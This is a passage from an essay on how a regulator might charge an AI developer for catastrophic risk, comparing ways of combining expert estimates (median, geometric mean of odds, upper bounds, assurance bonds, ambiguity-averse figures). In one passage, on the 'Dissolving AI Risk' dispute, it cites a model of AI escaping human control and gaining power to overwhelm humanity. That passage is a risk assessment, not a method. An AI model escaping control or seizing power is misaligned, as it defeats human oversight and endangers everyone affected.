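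However, Moulin's result shows only that an expert can't gain by misreporting the charge she wants, which may differ from the charge implied by the risk she believes in. Suppose the expert who believes the risk is 1% consults for the developer and wants the charge to be zero. If she answers zero, the median drops to 0.01% and the charge falls from $100 million to $10 million. A charge based on the mean would fall only from $3.73 billion to $3.59 billion. When neighbouring estimates are ten times apart, an expert can change the median tenfold by moving her answer from one side of it to the other, and a regulator can do the same by choosing who sits on the panel.

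Moulin proved that the median shares this property with a whole family of rules, so the regulator needs some other reason to choose it. To build one of these rules for seven experts, she adds six fixed numbers, which economists call phantom voters, to their answers and takes the middle of the thirteen. If three phantoms are at zero and three at 100%, she gets the ordinary median. If all six are at 100%, she gets the highest estimate. An expert has no more reason to lie under the second arrangement than under the first, so a regulator who wants only honest answers could equally well charge $20 billion.

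### Estimates as noisy measurements

The derivation of the mean assumed that one of the estimates is right. We could instead assume that each estimate is the true probability distorted by some error. If experts are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, and the true probability is 0.1%, three experts might say 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The median is then correct, but the mean is 0.37%, so a charge based on the mean would be nearly four times too large. Asking more experts would not fix this, because overestimates raise the mean more than underestimates lower it.

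This is probably the best statistical argument for a central figure, though it doesn't quite lead to charging on one. Seven noisy answers narrow down the true probability but don't settle it. The panel's estimates have a standard deviation of nearly two orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the regulator's remaining uncertainty about the centre is that figure divided by the square root of seven, or about three quarters of an order of magnitude. The lognormal formula from the seismic debate then puts the expected probability at about four times the centre, or roughly 0.3%. The regulator would charge about $300 million, three times as much as on the median and about a twelfth as much as on the mean. If the experts tend to make the same errors, seven answers narrow down the truth by less and the charge should be higher.

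### Averaging the odds

The geometric mean of odds, 0.075% on this panel, is the main rival to the median among central figures. Averaging the logarithms of the odds amounts to multiplying the odds together and taking a root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

where each o is one expert's odds and n is the number of experts.

In theory, the geometric mean of the experts' odds has the advantage that, when they agree on the strength of new evidence, it gives the same result whether the regulator combines the estimates before or after the experts revise them. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose the developer publishes a test result that all seven experts consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies her odds by ten, and the geometric mean also rises exactly tenfold, to 0.74%. The plain mean lacks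 this property. It becomes 16.6% if the experts revise their estimates first, but 27.9% if the regulator revises the old mean of 3.73%.

A defender of the mean can reply that worried experts thought such a test result more likely than sceptics did, so they deserve more weight once it arrives. If the regulator adjusts the weights accordingly, she gets 27.9% by either route. The geometric mean avoids the discrepancy only by holding the weights fixed, so experts who thought the evidence more likely gain no weight when it appears.

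Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has argued for the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts, partly because the arithmetic mean can lose information from experts with inside knowledge. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10%, and an insider puts it at either one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, so the insider's extra confidence has almost no effect. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

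That sensitivity has no limit. If the panel's most sceptical expert answered zero, the regulator would have to substitute a small number. Substituting one in a billion would give a charge of $28 million, and one in a trillion would give $10 million. The difference between those two probabilities doesn't matter to anyone who might suffer the harm. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1 while log odds are unbounded, so one unreliable source can shift an average of log odds by any amount.

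An extreme probability does not always reflect more knowledge. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts predicting the next twenty flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert claims to know much more, although 10% looks like the more moderate figure. Catastrophes in a single year are similar, because someone with no special knowledge would already give them a tiny probability.

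### What the accuracy records show

Sevilla's other reason is that the geometric mean of odds has a good record. Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested it in 2014 on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters, and it beat both the mean and the median. On roughly 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the average Brier score was 0.116 for the geometric mean, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. All three methods gave recent forecasts more weight. Without that weighting, every method scored 0.013 to 0.016 worse, more than twice the gap between the best and worst methods.

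These results are hard to apply to a charge on catastrophes. If an event has a true probability of 3.73%, a forecaster who always says 0.1% worsens her average Brier score by only 0.0013, far less than the differences above. Yet a regulator who relied on her would undercharge by a factor of 37. The logarithmic score would reveal the error because it penalizes overconfidence more heavily, and the geometric mean also did best on that score. But Metaculus then accepted only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so four of the panel's seven answers could not have appeared there.

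In the 2014 study, Satopää and colleagues found that the adjustment that most improved accuracy was pushing the pooled odds further from even odds, which forecasters call extremizing. *Aggregating Forecasts* explains that if three people start with no idea either way and each arrive at 75%, they have probably found somewhat different evidence, so the group should be more than 75% sure. Forecasters often extremize by raising the odds to the power of 2.5. Doing that to the panel's pooled odds shows the difficulty, since it gives about one in 65 million and a charge of roughly $1,500.

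*Average probabilities, not log odds* explains that independent evidence should move a group's estimate away from what everyone believed beforehand, which need not be 50%. If two experts both start at 10% and independent evidence moves each to 25%, the combined estimate is 50%, higher than either expert's own. For a catastrophe that everyone first thought very unlikely, independent grounds for worry could therefore justify a charge based on a risk above every estimate on the panel, which no average can produce.

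### Why the stakes favour the mean

The strongest objection to the geometric mean is that the right average depends on its purpose, and a charge for expected harm needs the average of the probabilities. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests averaging on the scale where the thing you care about is linear. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%. To find how long the world can expect to wait for it, a regulator should average the waiting times of 10 and 1,000 years, which gives 505 years, or a yearly chance of about 0.2%. To bill for next year's expected harm, she should average the probabilities, which gives 5.05%.

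Like the median, the geometric mean can give inconsistent totals when a regulator divides a risk into parts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the three add up to less than 100%. The shortfall is small here, but it grows with disagreement.

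Sevilla has since qualified his advice. He still recommends the geometric mean of odds for experts who have already taken everything into account, including each other's views. He recommends the mean for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, and suggests the median for data with badly calibrated outliers that cannot be removed. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what kind of disagreement the panel has. The XPT's groups stayed far apart after months of argument, which looks more like a conflict between rival views of the future than measurement error.

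### The dispute over "dissolving" AI risk

In 2022 a philanthropic fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimate that advanced AI, once invented, had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping human control. Froolow argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the best estimate was about 1.6%.

Froolow used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems, safe systems must be harder to build than unsafe ones, and the systems must gain enough power to overwhelm humanity. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. The average answers ranged from 57.0% to 97.2%, and their product was 18.7%. When Froolow asked the same people for the overall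 risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

Next, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the product small, and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. More than half of the 5,000 results were below 3%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and used the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, as the headline estimate.

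The simple mean of the same results was 9.7%, six times as high. The simulation did not lower the risk by itself, because when a computer draws the steps independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. The choice of average accounts for most of the apparent reduction, as the survey's figures show when they are combined in different ways:

| What the average combines | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
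|---|---|---|
| Answers to each step, with the six averages then multiplied | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| The 5,000 simulated forecasts | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers, multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

For one set of answers, the geometric mean is 18.7% if the analyst averages before multiplying and 1.6% if the analyst averages afterward. A regulator who adopted the geometric mean would have to settle that order in advance, and a developer would have a strong incentive to lobby for averaging last.

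Critics also pointed out that the headline figure of 1.6% is inconsistent with the simulation that produced it. About 7.6% of the simulated forecasts put the risk above 35%. If the forecasts are possible worlds, as Froolow treats them, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points (7.6% of 35%) to the overall chance of catastrophe.

The random mixing of respondents' answers is a separate weakness, and it explains why the bottom row of the table is higher than the middle one. Suppose one expert gives 10% to all six steps and another gives 80% to all six. Multiplying each expert's answers gives totals of one in a million and 26%, with a mean of 13%. Mixing their answers step by step gives a mean of 0.8%, because most of the mixtures contain several of the first expert's 10% answers. Mixing would be reasonable if people disagreed about each step for unrelated reasons, but optimists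 about one step are often optimists about the rest, and Froolow acknowledged that correlated answers would undermine the method.

Froolow defended the essay as an argument about the whole distribution, and conceded that either average was a plausible summary. On this view, the mean can mislead because it may match almost none of the cases it averages. This is a good warning for anyone planning a response to AI, since the right plan if the risk is 1% may be wrong if it is 50%. But a regulator has to set one charge before she learns which risk is the true one, and an average is a sensible basis for a sum of money. The low figure also depended heavily on extreme answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

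### What a median charge leaves out

The median reflects that three of the seven experts think the risk is above 0.1%, but not how far above, and no choice of averaging order can fix this. If those three all raised their answers to 90%, the median charge would still be $100 million, while a regulator who found all seven equally credible would expect $38.6 billion in harm. Even with the panel's actual answers, the median charge is less than 3% of the harm she expects.

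The shortfall weakens a developer's incentive to reduce risk. Safety work that costs $300 million and cuts the risk by four fifths would lower a median charge by $80 million and a mean charge by almost $3 billion, so the developer would save money overall only under the mean charge.

One compromise is to drop the highest and lowest answers and average the other five. Some forecasting groups trim their estimates this way before combining them. On this panel the trimmed mean is 1.22%, which gives a charge of $1.22 billion. Like the median, the trimmed mean protects against one wild answer, but it discards the 20% estimate whether or not that estimate is wild.

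A regulator can defend the $100 million charge as a measure of expected harm only if she gives the worried experts much less weight than the others. To bring the weighted mean down to 0.1%, she would have to believe there is about a 0.8% chance that any of the three highest estimates is right, compared with 43% if she weighted all the estimates equally.

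## The case for charging on an upper bound

Charging on the upper bound of the seven-expert panel's estimates means charging as if the most worried expert were right. The developer pays $20 billion, more than five times the $3.73 billion of harm expected by a regulator who finds all seven experts equally credible. Supporters of this rule accept that it will usually overcharge, because they think undercharging is worse.

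### Why overcharge on purpose

Suppose a model would earn its developer $800 million. If the true risk is 0.1% and the regulator charges as if it were 20%, the developer shelves the model rather than pay $20 billion. Society loses the profit and whatever users would have gained. If the true risk is 20% and the regulator charges as if it were 0.1%, the developer pays $100 million, releases the model and exposes other people to an expected loss of $20 billion.

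The mean already reflects this difference, since a charge of $3.73 billion would also stop an $800 million model. The two rules give different results only for models worth between $3.73 billion and $20 billion to their developers. A regulator who blocks a model worth $10 billion gives up that gain to avoid an expected harm of $3.73 billion, so she needs a further reason to block it.

Defenders of the upper bound often argue that some harm cannot be undone. If a charge is too high, the regulator can lower it next year and the developer can release the model then. If it is too low, the mistake may be impossible to correct, especially if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone can copy to run it.

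Suppose a model is worth $5 billion a year for ten years. There is a one-in-seven chance that its yearly risk is 20%. Otherwise the risk is about 1%, the average of the other six experts' answers. A year of research will show which is right. If the developer publishes the weights now, society's expected gain over the ten years, net of expected harm, is about $13 billion. If it waits a year and publishes only if the risk turns out to be low, the expected gain is about $31 billion. But a charge for one year's expected harm would not make the developer wait, because it would pay $3.73 billion and earn $5 billion.

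However, the regulator can solve this problem without using the highest estimate. She can bill the developer at release for all ten years of expected harm, since nobody can withdraw the weights. The bill would be $37 billion if the developer released now. If it waited a year and the research found the low risk, the bill would be about $9 billion, so the developer would choose to wait. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to charge for the whole period of exposure. It supports charging on the upper bound only if the regulator doesn't trust the one-in-seven weight.

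Defenders of the upper bound generally don't trust such weights. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, argue that for most important environmental problems nobody knows the probabilities. People who live near a dump for a new chemical, for example, have no records from which to estimate their cancer risk. Costanza and Cornwell think policymakers should plan for the worst outcome that science can't exclude, and that whoever profits from an activity should have to prove it is safer than that.

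If the regulator charges on the mean and the true risk is 20%, the public bears $16 billion of expected harm that the developer hasn't paid for. The developer can often reduce uncertainty about the risk more cheaply than anyone else, for example by letting outsiders test its model. But it can't find out how many people in the world want to start an epidemic, so the argument for making it pay for that uncertainty is weaker.

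### Upper bounds in American cancer regulation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used upper bounds to regulate chemicals that may cause cancer. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes its method at the time. The risk from very small doses is too low to measure directly, so the agency usually estimated it by fitting a curve to the number of tumours in animals given very large doses. The slope of that curve at low doses gives the chemical's potency, the added chance of cancer per unit of dose.

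The EPA used the steepest slope that the data could not rule out at the 95% confidence level, rather than the slope that fitted the data best. This usually doubled or tripled the estimated risk, and occasionally raised it by several orders of magnitude. The agency called the result a "plausible upper bound". In most cases the plausible lower bound was zero. Its revised guidelines of 2005 changed how it fits the curve but kept a 95% confidence limit.

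A 95% confidence limit differs from the 95th percentile of a panel of experts' estimates. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the best estimate of the risk at that dose is zero. But a true risk of 5.8% would still leave all 50 rats without tumours one time in twenty, so 5.8% is the 95% upper limit. That limit allows for luck in a small sample, but not for the possibility that the assumed dose-response curve has the wrong shape or that rats are a poor guide to people.

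A limit of this kind would be nearly useless for AI catastrophes. If the yearly risk were constant and ten years had passed without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit would be 26% a year, higher than any panelist's estimate.

About 95% of the experts on a panel gave an estimate at or below the panel's 95th percentile. That doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk is lower, because the experts may share a mistake. A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain an expert is. Lohn's two experts both say 25%, but one has firm evidence and the other has almost none. The well-informed expert's upper bound is also 25%, while the other's is 99.7%, because only 0.3% of her belief rules out a catastrophe. A regulator who wants an upper bound therefore has to specify whether that means the highest of the experts' best guesses or the highest probability that any of them considers possible.

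### A deposit instead of a tax

If a developer pays a $20 billion tax and its model proves harmless, the regulator has taken far too much. Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed making part of the charge refundable. The firm pays for known damage and also deposits a sum equal to the largest future damage that regulators consider possible. The deposit, called an assurance bond, earns interest in an account that the firm can't draw on. The firm gets back part of the deposit, with interest, if it shows that the worst case has not happened or would cost less than regulators feared. If damage occurs, the deposit pays for repairs and possibly compensation.

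For the panel's developer, a deposit covering the full worst-case loss would be $100 billion, however likely the experts thought that loss was. A regulator could instead ask for a deposit equal to the upper-bound charge of $20 billion. Suppose the deposit earns 4% interest and the developer could earn 10% elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong and the regulator returns the deposit after a year, it will have cost the developer 6% of $20 billion, or $1.2 billion. A tax of the same size would have cost the full $20 billion.

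The developer would also lose the deposit in a catastrophe. If it believes the risk is 20%, this adds $4 billion to its expected cost, but if it believes the risk is 0.1%, it adds only $20 million. A sceptical developer would therefore expect the whole arrangement to cost about $1.2 billion, less than a third of the charge on the mean. Refunds make it much cheaper to overestimate the risk, but they also weaken the incentive to be careful. Costanza and Cornwell expected the difference between the two interest rates to be minimal on average. If they are right, the deposit would cost a sceptical developer very little.

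Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, was mainly interested in how a deposit could encourage research into activities without precedent. He proposes that a firm deposit the expected loss for the familiar aspects of an activity and, for the unfamiliar ones, enough to cover the worst outcome that would not greatly surprise the regulator. The regulator reviews the sum as knowledge improves, so the firm has a reason to pay for research. If tests persuaded her to lower the AI developer's upper bound from 20% to 5%, the deposit would fall to $5 billion and save the developer $900 million a year. If she updated a tax in the same way, the developer would save even more, $15 billion, but it would never get back what it had already overpaid.

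The firm has no such reason to pay for research that it expects to raise the deposit. Perrings would use the interest on deposits to fund public research, and Costanza and Cornwell would have an independent, court-like body decide on refunds. Those decisions would be hard for AI, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the next will be safe. The body could return the deposit once a developer had permanently deleted a model and enough time had passed for any harm to appear. But if the developer had published the weights, copies would remain in use and there might never be a good time to return the money.

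Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, tested the idea with a computer game. Thirty-six people played 101 games in total. In each game, they managed a firm for 60 simulated years and chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first they paid for environmental damage after it happened. At some point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a deposit. The simulated firm did better under the deposit even with nobody playing. After an adjustment for this, players produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit when they paid afterwards as they did under the deposit.

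Players always faced the deposit second, though, when they had more practice, and scores rose as people played more games. The degree of uncertainty about how much the firm would have to pay for its damage made no clear difference to players' choices, although the experimenters had expected it to. The game is at best weak evidence about real companies.

Governments already require deposits or guarantees for smaller risks. In the United States, companies must post bonds to ensure they plug disused oil and gas wells on public land. According to Costanza and Cornwell, some mining bonds have been so small that companies found it cheaper to lose the money than to restore the site. But Boyd, who reviewed American rules of this kind in 2001, concluded that overall they significantly improve deterrence and cost recovery. A bond for an AI catastrophe would have to be vastly larger, and guarantees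 are in limited supply even for mines, according to *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands*.

### Distorted priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection to upper bounds is that they exaggerate some risks much more than others. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but the regulator's method overstates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and the regulator may drive people to use A, the more harmful chemical.

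They saw this danger in the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol, which critics feared would increase emissions of benzene, a cause of cancer. The agency estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher. For lead, it counted only harm seen at or near existing levels, and it left women out of its estimate of adult deaths because the evidence on blood pressure was statistically significant only for men. The lead rule survived because even the inflated benzene estimate, fewer than four cancers a year from petrol stations, was far smaller than the 5,000 deaths a year that the rule might prevent.

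An upper-bound charge could lead to the same mistake with two competing AI models. Suppose experts agree that the first has a 1% chance of causing the $100 billion loss. They think the second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a 10% risk, so its expected risk is 0.5%, half that of the first. The charge would be $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second, which would favour the more dangerous model.

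Blocking a product can also cause harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong demand for precaution forbids everything, including inaction, because every choice creates some risk. If a very high charge keeps a model that could help find new medicines off the market, some patients may die. Regulators may neglect those deaths because people are more likely to blame them for harm from products they allowed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration has this bias, worrying too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about delaying a good one.

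### How caution compounds

Analysts often estimate a risk by multiplying several quantities. For an engineered epidemic, these might be the number of serious attempts in a year, the chance that a model gives an attacker decisive help, and the chance that the disease then spreads. A cautious regulator may use a high value for each. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if she doubles the expected value of each of five independent factors, her estimate will be 32 times the expected risk.

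The same thing happens with percentiles. Take three independent factors that follow lognormal distributions with the same spread, σ, on the logarithmic scale. The 95th percentile of each lies 1.645σ above its median. If the regulator uses all three, the logarithm of her product lies 4.94σ above the centre. But the standard deviation of that logarithm is only √3 × σ, because a high value of one factor often coincides with a low value of another. Her estimate therefore lies

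(3 × 1.645σ) ÷ (√3 × σ) = 2.85

standard deviations above the centre, which is about the 99.8th percentile. She may think she has accepted a one-in-twenty chance that the true risk is higher, but she has accepted about one in 450. If the 95th percentile of each factor is ten times its median, her estimate is 1,000 times the median risk, while the true 95th percentile of the product is only about 54 times the median.

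The result assumes that the factors are independent. If they all rise and fall together, the product of the three 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of the product. Experts who worry about one step towards an AI catastrophe often worry about the others too, so the real exaggeration is probably smaller. The regulator can avoid the problem by calculating the whole distribution of the risk and taking a percentile only at the end.

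### Fixing the percentile in advance

The highest answer also depends on how many people the regulator asks. If one researcher in twenty would say 20% or more, a panel of seven has a 30% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of fifty has a 92% chance. The bigger panel will usually produce a higher charge even though nothing about the developer has changed. Nichols and Zeckhauser noticed the same flaw in the EPA's practice of using the most sensitive species tested, which made a chemical look more dangerous when scientists tested it on more species.

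A defender of the upper bound can reply that the regulator should choose a percentile before she sees any answers, because a percentile doesn't keep rising as the panel grows. By the simplest convention, the 95th percentile is the lowest answer that at least 95% of the panel do not exceed, so it is the same as the highest answer unless the panel has at least twenty members. With seven experts, the regulator could instead choose the 84th percentile, which German nuclear authorities use for earthquakes in the north of the country. The sixth expert's 5% would then set the charge at $5 billion. Like a charge on the median, it would stay the same however far the most worried expert raised her answer.

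Choosing the percentile in advance makes the charge harder to manipulate, but it is not a reason to prefer the 84th to the 95th, which on this panel costs the developer four times as much. Which percentile to use is a political decision about how often society is willing to undercharge.

Charging on a high percentile isn't always cautious either. If 39 of 40 experts say 0.01% and the other says 50%, the 95th percentile is 0.01%, which gives a charge of $10 million. The mean is 1.26%, which gives a charge of $1.26 billion. A regulator who wants to be sure to charge at least the expected harm would have to calculate both figures and use the higher one.

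Defenders of upper bounds also deny that regulators have exaggerated as much as critics claim. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputes that risk experts are overcautious. An upper bound covers only the dangers that somebody has thought to include, so it can still be too low. Even Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that regulators could not switch to expected values right away, because at several critical steps nobody can judge objectively how likely each estimate is to be right. Until biology improves, they write, regulators can only ask several experts for subjective probabilities. For AI, experts' subjective probabilities are the same disputed figures that led some people to prefer an upper bound.

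## The case for charging on an ambiguity-averse figure

People who favour an ambiguity-averse figure want a charge that starts from the mean of the experts' estimates and rises with their disagreement. The mean alone does not reflect how far the experts disagree, and charging on the highest estimate means disregarding the other six.

### Ellsberg's urns

The idea of ambiguity aversion goes back to a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. The first has 50 of each colour, and you don't know the mix in the second. You name a colour, draw a ball and win $100 if it matches. Most people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour they have to name.

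No single probability can justify both choices. If you prefer the first urn when betting on red, you must think red has less than a 50% chance in the second. If you also prefer the first urn when betting on black, you must think the same about black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg reported that some people wanted to keep their choices even after thinking about the contradiction, and defenders of ambiguity aversion don't regard it as a mistake. To them, a 3.73% risk from a long statistical record is like the urn with known odds, and a panel whose answers average 3.73% is like the urn with unknown odds. The regulator may reasonably treat the panel's risk as worse.

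### Turning the dislike into a charge

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known formal model in 1989. Their decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities that she can't rule out, and judges each option by its worst expected result under any of them. A regulator whose set contains all seven estimates would judge a release by the 20% estimate and charge $20 billion, the same as under the upper-bound rule.

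She gets a lower figure if she mostly trusts the equal weights behind the mean. Suppose she gives the mean 80% of her weight and the worst case 20%:

0.8 × 3.73% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.0%

The charge is $7.0 billion. She still takes the worst case, but only among weightings that give each expert at least four fifths of an equal share. The worst of these gives the remaining fifth of the total weight to the most worried expert, whose weight rises from 14% to 31%.

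The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses every estimate. The regulator puts each expert's expected loss through a function that makes large values count more than proportionately, then averages the results and converts back. The simplest such function is squaring, which gives

probability = √(w₁p₁² + w₂p₂² + …)

The three highest estimates, in percentage points, have squares of 400, 25 and 1, and the other four add almost nothing. The average of the seven squares is 60.9 and its square root is 7.8, so the charge is $7.8 billion. This root mean square also equals √(mean² + standard deviation²). The panel's standard deviation is 6.85 percentage points. If all seven experts agreed, the standard deviation would be zero and the charge would be based on the mean.

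The estimates give the regulator no reason to put 20% of her weight on the worst case, or to square the losses rather than cube them. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Model and parameter | Probability | Charge on a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no ambiguity aversion | 3.73% | $3.73 billion |
| Mixture, 10% on the worst case | 5.4% | $5.4 billion |
| Mixture, 20% on the worst case | 7.0% | $7.0 billion |
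| Mixture, 50% on the worst case | 11.9% | $11.9 billion |
| Smooth model, power of 1.5 | 6.0% | $6.0 billion |
| Smooth model, power of 2 (squaring) | 7.8% | $7.8 billion |
| Smooth model, power of 3 | 10.5% | $10.5 billion |
| Worst case only | 20% | $20 billion |

In the mixture, each percentage point of weight that she moves to the worst case adds $163 million. She could find her own parameter more easily by asking herself what known risk would be exactly as bad as a risk that one expert puts at zero and an equally credible one puts at 2%. If she says 1%, she has no ambiguity aversion and should charge on the mean. An answer of 1.2% corresponds to the mixture with 20% on the worst case, and 1.41% corresponds to squaring.

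Under these rules, the charge depends even more on the most worried expert than a charge on the mean does. Raising that expert's 20% estimate by one percentage point adds $314 million to the 20% mixture and about $370 million to the squared version, more than twice what it adds to a charge on the mean. If that expert left the panel, the squared version would fall from $7.8 billion to $2.1 billion. Someone who thinks the mean gives that expert too much influence will like these rules less.

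### Which estimates belong in the set

Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, points out that every rule of this kind depends on which probabilities the decision-maker considers, and that theorists say little about how to choose them. If the decision-maker includes every model that might be right (one review of hurricane modelling in Florida used 972), many of the rules recommend premiums that no customer would pay. Using only the most credible models requires a test of credibility, which may be arbitrary.

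Bradley proposes ranking nested sets of probabilities by how much confidence the evidence supports. Larger sets deserve more confidence but give less precise answers. Scientists judge how much confidence each set deserves, and the decision-maker judges how much she needs, which should be more when the stakes are higher.

Suppose the evidence best supported the panel's middle three estimates, then the next two, then the extremes. For a small loss, the regulator might charge on the highest of the middle three, 1%. For a $100 billion loss, she might use the middle five and charge on 5%, or use all seven and charge on 20%. Bradley's rule would therefore add a larger percentage to the charge for a $100 billion loss than for a $1 million one, whereas the rules in the table would add the same percentage to both. But ranking the estimates this way requires scientists to agree on how strong the evidence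 is, and AI experts disagree about that too.

An ambiguity-averse charge can also fall when knowledge improves, even if the average estimate stays the same. If new tests led all seven experts to agree on 3.73%, the squared version would drop by about $4 billion, while a charge on the mean wouldn't change. So the developer would have a reason to pay for the tests.

### What insurers add for ambiguity

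Insurers have long priced disasters whose odds are uncertain. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) describes three surveys of how they do it.

The first survey went to 1,165 American actuaries, of whom 463 replied. One question asked them to price a warranty on 100,000 computer parts that cost $100 each to repair. Some were given a known chance of failure and others an ambiguous one. If the parts fail independently, even an actuary who is averse to large losses but not to ambiguity itself will charge more when the odds are ambiguous, because a mistaken probability affects all the parts at once. The version in which either all the parts fail or none do is therefore a better test of ambiguity aversion. In that version, at a stated probability of 1%, the median price was about nine times as high under ambiguity. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing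 Insurance and Warranties*, found that these prices did not fit expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under known odds.

An AI catastrophe also either happens or doesn't, but a ninefold loading would raise the panel's charge to about $34 billion, more than the most worried expert's estimate implies. None of the formal models above can produce a charge above the one implied by the highest estimate in the set. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version of the question, and the loading was much smaller at higher probabilities. The median price only doubled when the stated chance was 10%.

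The second survey collected 171 questionnaires from underwriters at 43 insurance companies. Underwriters decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. For a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from a leaking underground storage tank, the average premium was equivalent to $17,500 if experts agreed on the chance and $27,000 if they disagreed widely. The third survey went to 1,390 underwriters at reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and similar firms, but only 123 gave valid answers.

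In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues separated two kinds of ambiguity that the earlier surveys had not distinguished. In an online experiment in 2008, 80 people from American insurance companies, most of them actuaries, set premiums for homes that might suffer $100,000 of damage from a fire, flood or hurricane. Each saw estimates from two modelling firms. In the known-odds version, both firms put the chance of damage at 1%. In the vague version, both put it between 0.5% and 2%. In the conflicting version, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%.

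| Who set the price | Stated probability | Premium under ambiguity, relative to known odds |
|---|---|---|
| Actuaries, warranty where all parts fail together | 1% | about 9 times |
| Underwriters, unnamed risk | 1% | about 1.5 times |
| Underwriters, earthquake | 1% | about 1.2 times |
| Underwriters, leaking storage tank | 1% | about 1.5 times |
| Reinsurers, unnamed risk | 0.5% | 1.5 times |
| Reinsurers, earthquake | 0.5% | about 1.3 times |
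| Reinsurers, defective products | 0.5% | about 1.7 times |
| Insurers in 2008, vague estimates | 0.5% to 2% | 1.25 times |
| Insurers in 2008, conflicting estimates | 0.5% and 2% | 1.3 times |

The gap between vague and conflicting estimates in the last two rows was not statistically significant. It also varied by hazard. When the firms disagreed, premiums were lower for fire and somewhat higher for floods and hurricanes, though chance could explain the increases. Participants may have expected experts to disagree about some hazards. More than half of those who priced hurricane cover when both firms put the risk at 1% thought the estimates were unusual.

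The loadings may partly reflect the choice of average rather than a charge for ambiguity. The 1% in the 2008 experiment is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. Their ordinary mean is 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged the two figures, with no ambiguity aversion, would also have charged 25% more than for a 1% risk. Measured against the ordinary mean, the loading for vague estimates disappears and the loading for conflicting ones shrinks to about 4%. Cabantous and colleagues also compared the premiums with the ordinary mean and found a loading, but they put the expected loss at $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250.

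The underwriters in the 1993 paper knew only that 1% was the best estimate and that experts disagreed widely about it. An underwriter who imagined estimates of 0.1% and 10% would have had reason to charge for a 5% risk. If the 4% figure is right, a smooth model with a power of about 1.2 would reproduce it. On the seven-expert panel, that model gives a charge of about $4.75 billion.

*Ambiguity and insurance* (Dietz and Walker, 2017) explains why an insurer might charge for ambiguity even if it cares only about profit. The insurer in the paper must keep its chance of ruin below a limit. When models give different estimates of how large a rare loss could be, a cautious insurer holds more money in reserve, and the premium covers the cost of holding it. The insurer still uses the ordinary mean to calculate the expected loss.

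A later application of this model to about five million homes in Florida used 15 rival hurricane models. If the insurer sets its reserve halfway between the most and least pessimistic models, it charges $11.3 billion a year, of which only $3.8 billion is the expected loss. If it reserves for the most pessimistic model, it charges $13.6 billion, 20% more. This reasoning supports a loading on a mandatory insurance premium but does little to justify one on a tax, because a government that taxes the risk isn't setting aside a reserve that ambiguity makes more expensive.

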